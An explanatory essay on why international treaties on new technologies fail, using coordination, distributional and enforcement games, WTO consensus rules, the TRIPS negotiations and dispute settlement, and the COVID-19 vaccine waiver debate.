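# Why governments struggle to agree treaties on new technologies, and what that implies for advanced AI

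## How treaties are made and three reasons they fail

A treaty is a written agreement between states, binding under international law on those that consent to it. Governments have tried to write treaties, or common rules with similar force, for many technologies while they were still new, including vaccines, genetically modified crops, biological weapons and digital trade. These talks often end with no treaty, a weak one, or one that the most important states don't join. Governments are now discussing rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

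Treaties fail for different reasons in different cases. In a coordination problem, every state would gain from a common rule, but each will follow it only if it expects the others to do so. In a distributional problem, states agree that some rule is better than none but disagree over which to adopt, because each version favours different states. In an enforcement problem, each state gains if all comply but gains more by breaking the rule while the others keep it. Any of these can end in coordination failure, in which states go without a rule that all of them would prefer to having none. It matters which problem is at work because the remedies have little in common. For example, inspections would not resolve a dispute between two governments over whose standard to adopt.

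### From mandate to amendment

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the standard rules for making treaties. Many of these rules apply only if the states concerned have not chosen different ones.

Talks usually begin with a mandate, in which governments decide what their negotiators will discuss and, often, when they should finish. In November 2001, for instance, ministers from the member governments of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers global trade rules, met in Doha and set a long agenda. Nearly all of the linked talks were to finish by 1 January 2005, according to the WTO.

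Negotiations end with adoption, which settles the treaty's wording. Under the Vienna Convention, adoption requires the consent of every state that helped draft the text, except at an international conference, where two thirds of the states present and voting are enough unless the same majority picks a different rule. Adoption does not bind any state, and signature usually doesn't either if the treaty requires ratification. However, a state that has signed must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state binds itself by ratifying the treaty, usually after its legislature has approved. The treaty then enters into force on the terms it sets, commonly after a certain number of ratifications. If it sets no terms, it enters into force once every state that negotiated it has agreed to be bound.

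Once a treaty is in force, its parties must carry it out in good faith and cannot use domestic law as an excuse for breaking it. It does not bind states that haven't joined, so when a conference adopts a treaty by a two-thirds vote, the outvoted states can stay out.

An amendment must go through the same sequence as the original treaty, and it does not bind a party that does not accept it, so two versions of a treaty can be in force at once. Trade β Blog's *Is it time for WTO members to rethink how ratifications work?* (2023) gives the example of the WTO's Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS). Côte d'Ivoire applies the text with an amendment that eases imports of patented medicines, while its neighbour Ghana applies the original. The amendment had passed by consensus, but the whole WTO membership has never ratified any new agreement or amendment.

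A party may leave a treaty on the terms its text allows. If the text has no exit clause, a party may leave only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give twelve months' notice. If one party commits a material breach of a multilateral treaty, the others can suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement. Any of them can also suspend its own performance without the others' agreement if the breach radically changes every party's position, as secret rearmament would under a disarmament pact.

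This process can take more than a decade. In December 1966, the General Assembly first called for the conference that wrote the United Nations' Vienna Convention. Delegates adopted the text in May 1969, and it entered into force in January 1980.

### Consensus, packages and clubs at the WTO

Many disputes over the rules for technology have ended up at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members usually decide by consensus. Under the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, members have reached consensus when no member present at the meeting formally objects, so both silence and absence count as assent. The Agreement also provides for a vote when consensus fails, normally decided by a majority of the votes cast. *Decision making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) traces the habit of deciding by consensus to the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and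 Trade (GATT), even though GATT's 1947 text mentioned only voting.

The rule is demanding in a body of 166 members. If each member had a 1% chance of blocking a given text, independently of the rest, the text would pass with probability 0.99^166, or about 19%. For even odds, each member's chance of blocking it would have to fall to roughly 0.4%. This is only an illustration, because real vetoes are not independent. Governments object in blocs, use one another's objections as cover, or drop an objection when they find themselves alone, and drafters remove in advance whatever they expect to provoke one. If objections cluster on the same few texts, more of the other texts can pass, so the true figure for a 1% average could be a good deal higher than 19%.

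Trade negotiators have tried to get past the veto by combining many subjects into one deal. Under the single undertaking, as the WTO puts it, "Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed." A government that dislikes the terms on farm tariffs may accept them for the sake of the terms on textiles. Tying a concession on one subject to a gain on another, known as issue linkage, can win agreement to a package whose parts would fail separately. Negotiators introduced the single undertaking in the Uruguay Round, the trade talks that began in 1986, to stop the talks from advancing only on subjects that interested some countries. By the end of the round they were using it to secure the package that created the WTO, and in the Doha Round, according to *Towards a more balanced approach to WTO negotiations*, it became an almost immutable principle. But it also means that a stalemate on one subject holds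 up all the others. The WTO's *Modalities, formulas and modes* describes more than a decade of "desultory" Doha talks, after which members increasingly questioned the practice.

The other way round a veto is a plurilateral agreement, which binds only the members that join it. But the WTO's ministers can add such an agreement to its rulebook "exclusively by consensus", so even a member that would not be bound by the agreement can block its addition.

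In March 2026, India blocked the incorporation of the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement, a pact among some WTO members, into the WTO's rules. The pact's parties had first asked ministers to incorporate it in February 2024, as Van den Bossche recounts in *In search of consensus on WTO consensus decision-making*. When they asked again at the 2026 ministerial conference in Yaoundé, only India objected. Geneva Watch (2026), a trade newsletter, counted 165 of 166 members in support, while Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, put the number at around 130, close to the 129 participants counted by IISD, a research institute. The higher figure presumably includes members that had not joined the pact but did not oppose its incorporation. India said it wanted legal safeguards for such agreements in general before members incorporated any particular one, according to India Shipping News' *The 14th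 Ministerial Conference of the WTO concluded on March 30, 2026* (2026).

A majority cannot change these rules, as Naidu (2026) explains in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*. Ministers spend ninety days seeking consensus on whether to send a proposed amendment to the members, and if that fails they may send it by a two-thirds vote. But an amendment to the consensus rule, or to the clause on adding plurilateral agreements, takes effect only once every member has accepted it. Several governments have therefore proposed changing how members apply the rules without amending the text, for example by requiring an objector to give reasons. Australia has argued that members could lawfully start voting immediately. According to Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026), there was little prospect of agreement in October 2026. Members were still debating how to discuss reform, and the next ministerial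 conference was due in 2028.

### The three problems as games

Voting rules affect how easily a single state can block a proposed treaty. A state's reasons for blocking a treaty, or breaking it later, depend on what it stands to gain. Game theorists study these incentives with two-by-two games, in which two states have two choices each. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the first state's payoff, then the second's.

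| Problem | Both choose X | First X, second Y | First Y, second X | Both choose Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination (X: follow the rule; Y: ignore it) | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Distributional (X: first state's standard; Y: second state's standard) | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Enforcement (X: comply; Y: cheat) | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The coordination problem here is an assurance game. Each state does best by doing what it expects the other to do, whether that is following the rule (a payoff of 3 against 2) or ignoring it (1 against 0). Both outcomes are stable, so which one occurs depends on the states' expectations. With these payoffs, a state will follow the rule only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to follow it. A treaty that takes effect only after enough ratifications is a sensible remedy, since no state has to go first.

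In the distributional problem, two states must settle on one of two rival standards. The state whose preferred standard is adopted gets 3 and the other gets 1, while a mismatch gives both nothing. Once both have adopted the same standard, neither has a reason to leave it, so they disagree only over which one to choose. In the game's mixed equilibrium, each state holds out for its own standard three times in four. The two then match only three times in eight and average 0.75 each, which is less than the loser would have got by giving way at the start. Issue linkage can help. If the states face two such choices at once and settle one in each state's favour, both get a total of 4.

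Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, argued that conflicts over broadcasting, the division of the radio spectrum, telecommunications and remote sensing were disagreements about which point on the Pareto frontier to choose. The frontier is the set of deals from which no state can do better without another doing worse, so states can all gain by reaching it and still disagree bitterly over which deal to choose. Krasner used interests and relative power to explain which states prevailed.

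The enforcement problem is a prisoner's dilemma. It has the same payoffs as the coordination problem, except that a state that cheats while the other complies gets 5 instead of 2. Each state now does better by cheating whatever the other does (5 against 3 if the other complies, 1 against 0 if it cheats), so both end up with 1 when they could each have had 3. Reassurance doesn't help, because a state gains even more by cheating if it is sure the other will comply.

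### How soon a cheat must be caught

States meet repeatedly, however, and a state that cheats today can lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. In each period, a state receives T if it cheats while the other complies, R if both comply and P if both cheat. A discount factor d, between 0 and 1, measures how much a state values the next period compared with this one. Suppose that each state complies until it discovers the other cheating, that discovery takes k periods, and that neither state complies again afterwards.

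Complying for ever is worth R + dR + d²R + …, which sums to R/(1 − d). Cheating brings T for the first k periods and P for the rest, which sums to [T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k]/(1 − d). Compliance is at least as good as cheating when

R ≥ T − d^k(T − P), or, rearranged, d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is one half. If d is 0.9, then d^6 is 0.53 and d^7 is 0.48, so the other side must discover cheating within six periods to deter it. Compliance is worth a total of 30, compared with 28.7 for cheating that lasts six periods and 30.9 for cheating that lasts seven. If the state is more patient, with d at 0.95, the limit rises to thirteen periods.

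Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether parties keep to an agreement, and it affects k. It is not always available, because inspectors who can find cheating can often find military secrets as well. The economist Scott Barrett and others call an agreement self-enforcing when the condition holds for every party without an outside enforcer and each party also benefits from joining.

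The formula assumes that the victim can still retaliate after k periods, but in some conflicts it cannot. The faction that seizes the state after a civil war may cripple its opponents with one breach of a power-sharing deal, so the threat of later retaliation does not deter it. In such cases, the deal depends on the response window, which is the time a state has to act after a rival starts to break the agreement and before the breach becomes decisive. If detection takes longer than that, the deal cannot be sustained, however patient the parties are.

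### Bargaining first, enforcement second

The civil-war example comes from the political scientist James Fearon. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), he argues that almost every attempt at cooperation contains a distributional problem followed by an enforcement problem, because there are nearly always many ways to write a treaty and states have to settle on one before they can enforce it. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to ask which of the two problems a negotiation poses, and that Krasner's contrast between them is a false choice.

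Fearon's model treats bargaining and enforcement as two successive stages. Two states first hold out over two possible deals, each preferring a different one, and both suffer from having no agreement until one gives way. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal. Compliance requires the condition derived above, in continuous form, to hold for the state with the worse terms, so lopsided deals are harder to enforce.

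The surprise is in the first phase. Put the two deals at x and y on a scale from 0 to 1, let c₁ and c₂ be the states' costs of going without an agreement, and let r be the discount rate, which is low for patient states. If neither side gives way at once, the expected time until agreement is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

As the discount rate r falls towards zero, the delay grows without limit, because a patient state values the better terms over all future years and loses little by waiting for them. In Fearon's example, with x = 1, y = 0, costs of 5 on each side and a discount rate of 10% a year, the expected delay is one year; at 5% it is two years. Earlier theorists thought a long future helped cooperation because it makes retaliation matter. Fearon agrees, but adds that a long future also makes states bargain harder.

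This account fits the history reasonably well. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, governments made the decisive concessions only just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. In the Uruguay Round, even such deadlines passed while the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to move on farm subsidies. In arms control, the main obstacle shifted from checking compliance to agreeing terms. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections, which it expected the Americans to use for spying, and there was little serious bargaining. Once the superpowers could count each other's missiles by satellite, they did bargain, and the hard part was agreeing which missiles to include and how many each side could keep.

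Fearon calls the evidence preliminary, and a weakness of the model is that it allows only two possible deals. If states can propose any split and know each other's position, standard bargaining theory predicts immediate agreement, but under uncertainty it makes no single prediction.

Fearon also warned that case histories can make fear of cheating seem a rarer obstacle than it is. Governments that expect cheating to go unpunished have no reason to bargain seriously, so they either hold no talks or sign something vague. The negotiations with long records are therefore mostly those in which enforcement already looked manageable. A historian who studies only these will find governments arguing over terms. Fearon's partial solution is to study a whole issue over time, including the years when nobody negotiated.

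### What a new technology adds

Most of this would also apply to treaties on fishing or tariffs. A new technology adds a problem of timing, which David Collingridge described in his 1980 book, *The Social Control of Technology*. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018). By the time the need is clear, he argued, change has become expensive and difficult. This is partly for political reasons, because groups with an interest in keeping the technology in use have by then grown up around it, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains.

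The Collingridge dilemma means that treaty-makers can write rules most easily before anyone knows a technology's effects. At that stage the payoffs in the table are guesses, and a government that cannot yet see a harm sees little to gain from a common rule against it. Later the payoffs are clearer, but so are the losses to the firms and ministries that the rule would hurt. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* describes control at that point as "costly and slow", though Collingridge did not hold that it always fails.

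Early ignorance can also help states agree, though. Suppose neither state knows which of the two standards, with payoffs (3, 1) and (1, 3), will favour it. Each then expects 2 from either standard and nothing from a mismatch, so they could choose by coin toss. Uncertainty helps when it is about who will gain, when the states share it, and when they commit before finding out. If each government is confident that its own firms will lead, both will see a common rule as a handicap. Uncertainty about whether there is anything to gain does not help either.

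Private knowledge is an even greater obstacle. Fearon (1995) had already identified it as a cause of failed bargains, because states know their own capabilities and resolve better than others do and have reason to misrepresent them. In the 1998 model, a state that could live without a deal proves it by holding out, which delays agreement.

An agreement made under uncertainty also has to hold once the states learn what it is worth to them. Suppose two states sign a pact expecting compliance to bring each of them 3, but it brings 4 to one and 2 to the other. With T = 5, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the state that gets 2 will now comply only if the other would catch it cheating within two periods, whereas detection within six was enough before. Inspections designed for the expected payoffs may be too slow for the actual ones.

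Treaties can also fail because the technology changes too quickly. A treaty that needs years of ratifications can be out of date on the day it enters into force, and any amendment must be ratified too. Rapid change also increases what a state can gain by cheating before it is caught. If T rises from 5 to 7, and the victim's loss rises with it, the six periods shrink to three. Rapid change may make bargaining easier, however. In Fearon's model, states have less reason to hold out for better terms when a deal will matter for a shorter time, so governments may agree sooner on a rule that they all expect to replace in a few years than on one meant to last.

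## Patents, trademarks and designs, and how the WTO got rules on them

The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, is one of the few demanding treaties on technology that most governments have joined. They agreed to it after two earlier attempts had failed, even though many expected to lose from it.

### Who gains from a patent

A manufacturer can own several kinds of rights in one product. In a kettle, a patent might cover a new heating element. The patent lets the inventor stop anyone else from making, using or selling the invention, usually for twenty years, and in return the inventor must publish how it works. A trademark covers the name or logo that identifies the maker, and an industrial design covers the kettle's appearance. Each right applies only in the country that granted it, so a firm that exports to fifty countries relies on fifty governments to keep copies off the market.

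Those governments don't all have the same reason to help. Suppose a new product would be worth 4 a year to a country's consumers if competing firms sold it at cost. If the demand curve is a straight line, a patent holder charging the most profitable price leaves consumers with 1 and makes a profit of 2. The remaining 1 is lost because some people no longer buy the product. A country whose firm holds the patent therefore loses 1 for each year of protection, while a country that imports the product loses 3, because the profit goes abroad.

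Patents also encourage invention, but a country that offers weak protection still enjoys the inventions that other countries' patents pay for. Saggi (2016), in *Trade, Intellectual Property Rights, and the World Trade Organization*, sets out a model of this by the economists Gene Grossman and Edwin Lai. Each of two countries chooses how long to protect inventions, t for the first and t′ for the second. The first lengthens its protection until

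C − c − μπ = γ · M[CT − (C − c)t] / (Mt + M′t′).

The left side is the loss from slightly longer protection. C is what consumers gain each year from a product without a patent (4 above), c is what they gain from one with a patent (1 above), π is the patent holder's profit, and μ is the country's share of the world's inventions. The right side is the benefit from the extra inventions. M and M′ are the sizes of the two markets, T is a product's useful life, and γ is the percentage by which invention rises when the reward for it rises by 1%.

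If two markets are the same size, all the inventors are in one of them, γ is 0.25 and there is no discounting, the inventing country protects products for 57% of their useful life. The importing country offers no protection, because protection would cost it 3 and bring a benefit of at most 1.75. If it matched the 57%, the two countries' combined gains from new products would rise by about 6%, to their maximum. But the inventing country would be 53% better off and the importing country 32% worse off.

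This problem is harder than the distributional one in the two-by-two game, where the losing state still preferred its rival's standard to none. Here the importer does better without a rule, so it will agree only if the exporter compensates it or makes refusing worse for it. The exporter could fully compensate the importer and still come out ahead, because its gain in this example is about a third larger than the importer's loss.

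### Two attempts that failed

The United States first proposed a narrow code on stopping goods with counterfeit trademarks at the border, in 1978, near the end of the Tokyo Round of trade talks. Adrian Otten, who worked on the subject for 25 years at the GATT secretariat and then the WTO's, recalls that only the European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union (EU), had backed it by the time the round closed in 1979. His account appears in Watal and Taubman's *The Making of the TRIPS Agreement* (2015), a collection of memoirs by people who took part in the later talks. Canada and Japan supported a revised draft in 1982, but ministers ordered only a study of whether GATT should act. The experts who finished that study in 1985 thought counterfeiting was a growing problem but could not agree that GATT was the place to deal with it.

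The other attempt concerned the Paris Convention of 1883, which is administered by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. The convention requires each member to treat foreign inventors no worse than its own, but lets members decide which inventions can be patented and for how long. In the early 1980s developing countries wanted to loosen it further. They asked for wider powers to license an invention to a local firm without the owner's consent, even on terms that would shut the owner out of the market. Industrial countries, most firmly the United States, refused and wanted stronger protection. Four sessions of a diplomatic conference between 1980 and 1984 produced no text.

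Each side preferred the old convention to the other's revision, and WIPO covered no other subject on which either could offer concessions in exchange. Legal Anthology's *The TRIPS Negotiations* explains the move to GATT by the repeated failure to revise this convention and its counterpart on copyright.

### Getting the subject into the trade talks

In GATT, countries that exported technology could offer trade concessions in return for the rules they wanted, or withhold access to their markets. By the mid-1980s much of American industry believed that copying abroad was reducing its sales, and exporters were also worried because the dollar had almost doubled in value between 1978 and 1985. In 1984 Congress made weak protection of intellectual property grounds for retaliation under Section 301, a law that lets the US government penalise trade practices it considers unfair. In 1986 the heads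 of Pfizer and IBM helped to form a lobby of large American companies, which recruited business federations in Europe and Japan and in 1988 published with them a joint outline of the agreement they wanted. Thomas Cottier, a Swiss negotiator, considers this lobbying critical at the start, but not enough to explain the result.

When ministers launched the Uruguay Round in September 1986, they gave negotiators a mandate on intellectual property that was clear only about counterfeit goods. The rest was vague enough for everyone to sign, and the negotiating group spent much of the next two years arguing over what it meant. The United States wanted common standards for patents, designs and copyright, and rules on how national courts should enforce them. India and Brazil led the opposition. They thought each country should strike its own balance in patent law, and that any international discussion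 of it belonged in WIPO. Even the European Communities did not fully support the American position until mid-1988.

Meanwhile, the United States was increasing pressure on countries that resisted GATT rules on intellectual property. In 1988 Congress created "Special 301", a yearly review of other countries' intellectual property laws, and that October the United States put 100% tariffs on some Brazilian exports because Brazil did not patent medicines. Developing countries could keep the subject out of GATT, but each would then have to negotiate on it alone with the United States.

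### Textiles, farm goods and the final package

A ministerial meeting in Montreal in December 1988 came close to a deal but collapsed when Latin American farm exporters decided they were being offered too little. Four subjects remained open: intellectual property, agriculture, textiles and emergency protection against imports. Governments settled all four together in April 1989. Developing countries agreed to negotiate on everything the industrial countries had asked for. In return, they kept open the question of whether the results would belong to GATT, and won a promise that negotiators would consider their development goals. They also got a commitment to settle disputes multilaterally. That commitment, which Japan also wanted, was aimed at Section 301.

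Five full drafts followed in the spring of 1990, including one from fourteen developing countries, among them India, Brazil and China. When ministers met in Brussels that December, some developing countries still wanted GATT to include only border measures against counterfeits, and about 25 other substantive points were unsettled. The talks on agriculture then broke down again, and Argentina's minister immediately burst into the room where negotiators were working on TRIPS to stop them. Latin American exporters would not let the TRIPS text advance without progress on farm trade.

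Negotiators completed most of the text in the autumn of 1991, and the chair decided the last three points himself. In 1993 the United States asked for five changes and got none, though it won a late limit on compulsory licences for semiconductor technology. Canada and many developing countries obtained a moratorium, which has since lapsed, on complaints that allege harm without a breach of the agreement.

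Under the single undertaking, governments wrote a new GATT instead of adding TRIPS to the old one, put it inside the WTO alongside TRIPS, and made WTO membership conditional on accepting both. A country that stayed out would lose the trade rights it already had. India, which in 1986 could refuse patents on medicines and keep its access to American and European markets, could no longer do both in 1994.

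### What members must do

TRIPS took effect on 1 January 1995. Members must offer patents on inventions in all fields of technology for at least twenty years from the filing date, which ended the common practice of excluding medicines. They must protect industrial designs for at least ten years and let owners renew trademarks indefinitely. They must also give owners workable ways to enforce these rights in court and at customs. According to Cottier, international law previously had no rules on such enforcement. Governments may still license a patent without its owner's consent under certain conditions, and they have argued over those conditions ever since, most recently over COVID-19 vaccines.

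Rich countries had one year to comply. Developing countries had five years, plus another five to introduce product patents in fields where they had not offered them before. The least-developed countries were to comply by 2006, but members have repeatedly extended that deadline, which is now 2034.

### Who paid

Rich countries mostly had strong patent laws already, so it was mainly other countries that had to change theirs. *Reaping what you sow* (McCalman, 2001) estimated how much income would move between countries if they harmonised patents as TRIPS implies. The estimated transfers were large, and the United States gained the most. Much of the money came from developing countries, but Canada, Britain and Japan also contributed sizable amounts.

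Japan and Britain had supported the agreement, although McCalman estimates that it left them somewhat worse off. This suggests that governments were weighing the whole trade package, or listening to their exporters more than to their consumers. A transfer between countries is also different from a loss to the world. The higher prices that importing countries pay can finance research that benefits them later, but whether this makes up for the higher prices depends on how much research they finance.

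Critics doubted that stronger protection in developing countries would encourage innovation, because most of these countries were too small a market to influence what anyone invented. Saggi replies that TRIPS raised protection in all of them at once, and that middle-income countries' share of world output grew from about 31% in 1990 to 47% in 2013. Grossman and Lai's model also supports stronger protection in poorer countries, although they found that efficiency does not require identical rules. Edwin Lai and a co-author later calibrated a version with many countries. In that version, even the American level of protection everywhere would not have been excessive, because governments are more tempted to free-ride when there are more countries.

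Supporters also predicted that stronger patents would attract foreign investment and technology. Developing countries' share of global inflows of foreign direct investment did rise, from around 17% in 1990 to 59% in 2013. But China was industrialising and tariffs were falling over the same years, so much of that increase would probably have happened without TRIPS.

### Bargain or coercion

People who call TRIPS a bargain can point to two gains for developing countries. Importing countries ended their quotas on textiles and clothing by 2005, the year the main patent obligations took full effect in developing countries, and Otten writes that the dates were matched deliberately. The talks also brought agriculture under trade commitments, which had largely excluded it. The divisions in the talks varied by issue and were not simply between rich and poor countries. Old World and New World countries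 disagreed over protecting regional names for food and drink, India sided with the main proponents of TRIPS on parts of copyright, and Canada was on the defensive over medicines. Developing countries used these divisions to win exceptions they could hardly have obtained by negotiating with the United States alone.

Ungphakorn writes in *How 'Dialogue Of The Deaf' Produced A Sound Tool For Policy-Making* that the negotiators' memoirs challenge the view that major powers imposed a plan. The memoirs are valuable evidence of who conceded what, but weaker evidence of whether the agreement was fair, because the contributors had negotiated it or worked for the secretariat, and the WTO published their book.

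The argument that countries were coerced into accepting the rules rests on the consequences of refusing. Brazil had already faced tariffs over a patent law that the Paris Convention allowed. By 1994, refusal also meant losing rights under GATT. Even the concession on textiles looks less generous given that rich countries were demanding something in return for removing quotas that had been an exception to GATT's own principles.

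The promised protection from unilateral penalties has not lasted either. In November 2026, Brazil asked for a WTO panel on new duties of 25% and 12.5% that the United States had imposed as a result of Section 301 investigations (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026).

Much of this disagreement is about what to compare the agreement with. A model by Lai and Larry Qiu, which Saggi also reviews, shows how both sides can gain when the poorer region adopts the richer one's patent rules and the richer one opens its market for traditional goods. The model measures those gains against a breakdown in talks, after which the rich region sets whatever tariff suits it best. Compared with trade as it stood in 1985, the same deal could leave the poorer region worse off. Developing countries did bargain over TRIPS, and in places bargained well,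 but American threats had made their alternative to a deal worse before they started negotiating.

### Procedure passes, substance stalls

Attempts to go beyond TRIPS have mostly failed. In 2001 WIPO's members began to discuss a Substantive Patent Law Treaty, which would have given them common tests for whether an invention is new and inventive enough to patent. The United States and Japan wanted to limit the treaty to a few such tests. Brazil, India and others also wanted it to protect public health and require applicants to disclose where they had obtained genetic material. The talks stalled in 2006.

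The United States, the EU, Japan and eight other governments negotiated the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement outside the WTO and WIPO, which meant that India, Brazil and China could not block it. They finished in 2010. However, the secrecy of the talks and the provisions on internet piracy provoked large protests in Europe, and in July 2012 the European Parliament rejected the agreement by 478 votes to 39. It needs six ratifications to take effect, and only Japan has ratified it. Leaving out the opponents made the text easier to agree, but it also left out countries where much of the counterfeiting took place, and the agreement offered legislatures no concessions on other subjects to offset the controversy.

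Governments have found it easier to agree treaties on procedure. WIPO's members concluded one on patents in 2000, and in November 2024 they adopted the Riyadh Design Law Treaty by consensus. It standardises what an applicant must file to register a design and covers matters such as renewals and changes of ownership, but it does not set how long protection lasts. According to IPwars' *A Designs Law Treaty* (2024), the draft had offered either a minimum of fifteen years or a choice between that and the ten years in TRIPS. Delegates could not agree, so they dropped the subject and added a clause leaving the substance of design law to each country.

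A common application form saves money for designers everywhere, including those in importing countries, and costs consumers nothing. Once most offices use it, a government has little reason to create its own. Agreeing on a form is therefore close to a pure coordination problem, whereas an extra five years of protection moves income from countries that buy designs to countries that sell them. Even so, the talks on the Riyadh Design Law Treaty took nearly two decades, partly because African governments wanted the right to ask applicants about their use of traditional culture, which went beyond procedure.

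Low stakes also give governments little reason to hurry. The treaty needs fifteen ratifications or accessions, and by August 2026 it had four, from Albania, El Salvador, Georgia and Saudi Arabia, according to Petosevic's *Georgia Accedes to Riyadh Design Law Treaty* (2026). The 28 signatories listed in WIPO's *Riyadh Design Law Treaty* (2026) include Britain, Switzerland and Indonesia, but not the United States, China, Japan or India.

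### How the WTO enforces its rules

TRIPS differed from earlier intellectual property treaties because members could enforce it through trade. A government that believes another has broken WTO rules first asks for consultations. If these fail, it can ask for a panel of independent experts. The other government can delay the panel once but cannot prevent it. The panel's report becomes binding unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. This reverses the usual consensus rule, under which the loser could have blocked the ruling.

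A government that still does not comply may face retaliation, which the other members authorise in the same way. The complainant can withdraw trade concessions up to the value of the harm it suffers. It should look first to the sector in dispute, then to other sectors under the same agreement, and finally to other agreements. A country that fails to protect patents can therefore face tariffs on its textiles. Small countries can also suspend intellectual property rights in response to violations of other trade rules. Ecuador won permission to do this to European firms in 2000 in a dispute over bananas, and Antigua won similar permission against the United States in 2013 in a dispute over online gambling. Tariffs would have hurt their own consumers and had little effect on the EU or the United States. Neither country used the power, and a government that does so risks offending the investors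 it wants to attract.

Retaliation covers only harm done after the compliance period ends, so a government that breaks the rules keeps whatever it gained during the years of litigation. Those years are part of the delay k in the formula for detecting a cheat.

Since December 2019, a government that loses a WTO dispute has often been able to escape the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which needs three members to hear a case and no longer has any. WTO members fill the seats by consensus, and the United States objects each time. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 WTO members, proposed filling the vacancies for the 102nd time, and the United States refused again. It complains that the body created rights and obligations that governments had never negotiated, and it has listed 56 examples from between 2000 and 2019. According to METI, Japan's economy ministry, all WTO members,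 including the United States, promised in June 2022 to hold talks aimed at having a working dispute system by 2024.

The WTO's appeals court has no judges, so an appeal leaves a panel's ruling unresolved. Even governments that want the court restored have used this. In November 2025, for example, the EU appealed a ruling in Indonesia's favour, according to the advocacy group Third World Network.

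### The dispute over China's anti-suit injunctions

Some members have set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which participants send their appeals to arbitrators and accept the result. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists 34 participants, counting the EU as one. China, Japan, Brazil and Britain take part, while the United States, India and Indonesia do not.

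The EU and China used the same kind of arbitration in a dispute over patents that are essential to telecommunications standards. Phone makers need these patents to build phones that work on mobile networks, so the owners undertake to license them on fair terms, but the two sides often go to court over the price. In August 2020, China's Supreme People's Court held that Chinese courts could forbid a patent owner to pursue its case abroad and fine it 1 million yuan a day if it disobeyed (National Law Review, *WTO Reverses on Appeal EU's Loss Regarding China's Anti-Suit Injunctions*, 2025). A court in Wuhan soon went further and barred the American firm InterDigital from seeking an injunction against Xiaomi, or asking a court to set the royalty, anywhere else in the world. Such anti-suit injunctions favoured Chinese phone makers, which pay royalties, over the European and American firms that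 collect them.

The EU opened a WTO case in February 2022. In July 2023, before the panel reported, the two sides agreed to arbitrate any appeal. Neither yet knew which of them would want to appeal, and the winner probably would not have agreed afterwards. In February 2025, the panel largely rejected the EU's claims about the injunctions. The arbitrators reversed its main findings that July, in the award published as the WTO's *China* (2025). They held that a member must apply TRIPS at home "without frustrating the functioning" of other members' systems for protecting intellectual property, and that China's unwritten policy broke this rule. The EU lost on two lesser points.

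China told the WTO that its Supreme People's Court had withdrawn the policy on 23 September 2025, two months after the award. In a statement in EU Reporter's *Following WTO ruling favourable to EU, China announces withdrawal* (2026), the European Commission said it was still monitoring compliance because the policy had never been written down. China IPR's *China's ASI Strategic Retreat and WTO Compliance* (2026) reported no new injunctions of this kind since the ruling, but judged China's compliance partial. It reported that ordinary searches of the court's websites did not find the notice, and that court publications still presented the earlier injunctions as a success.

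The award has drawn the same objection that the United States makes to the Appellate Body. South Centre's *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance* (2026) argues that the arbitrators departed from the established reading of TRIPS and narrowed governments' freedom to set their own policy. European courts have begun issuing orders of their own to stop litigants from interfering with their cases, so China may not want to commit to one course of action.

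The underlying dispute over royalties continues. In March 2026 the WTO set up a panel on a second EU complaint, which challenges China's claim that its courts can set worldwide licence fees without both sides' consent.

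## The COVID-19 vaccine waiver and the pandemic agreement

On 2 October 2020, two months before Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, India and South Africa asked the other WTO members to suspend much of TRIPS for the rest of the pandemic. Their request, *Waiver from Certain Provisions of the TRIPS Agreement* (WTO, 2020), covered patents, copyright, industrial designs and undisclosed information, which includes trade secrets and the test results firms give to regulators. It applied to anything that could prevent, contain or treat COVID-19, including masks and ventilators. A waiver would have freed governments from their duty to grant and enforce these rights, but it would not have cancelled any patent. Each government would then have had to change its own law.

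### Compulsory licences and the shipment to Rwanda

Article 31 of TRIPS already let governments issue a compulsory licence, which allows a firm to make a patented product without the owner's consent as long as the owner receives "adequate remuneration". The firm must normally try to negotiate with the owner first, though governments can waive this requirement in an emergency. Article 31(f) adds a more awkward condition, that the licensed goods must go mainly to the domestic market. This is a problem for countries without drug factories, because they have no local firms to license and other countries cannot license theirs mainly to supply them.

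WTO members created an exception in 2003. Under it, the importing country tells the WTO which medicine it needs and how much, and the exporting country licenses production of exactly that quantity. The medicine must come in distinctive packaging so that traders can't easily divert it. Members later added the exception to TRIPS as Article 31bis, an amendment that applies in Côte d'Ivoire but not in Ghana.

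The exception has led to one export deal. Canada passed the necessary law in 2004, Rwanda asked for a combined HIV drug in July 2007, and Canada licensed the generic manufacturer Apotex that September. Apotex delivered about 15 million tablets in 2008 and 2009. It blamed the procedure for the delay and said it would not go through it again. Defenders of the mechanism reply that Canada granted the licence about two weeks after Apotex applied, and that few countries needed the mechanism while they could buy cheap generics from India.

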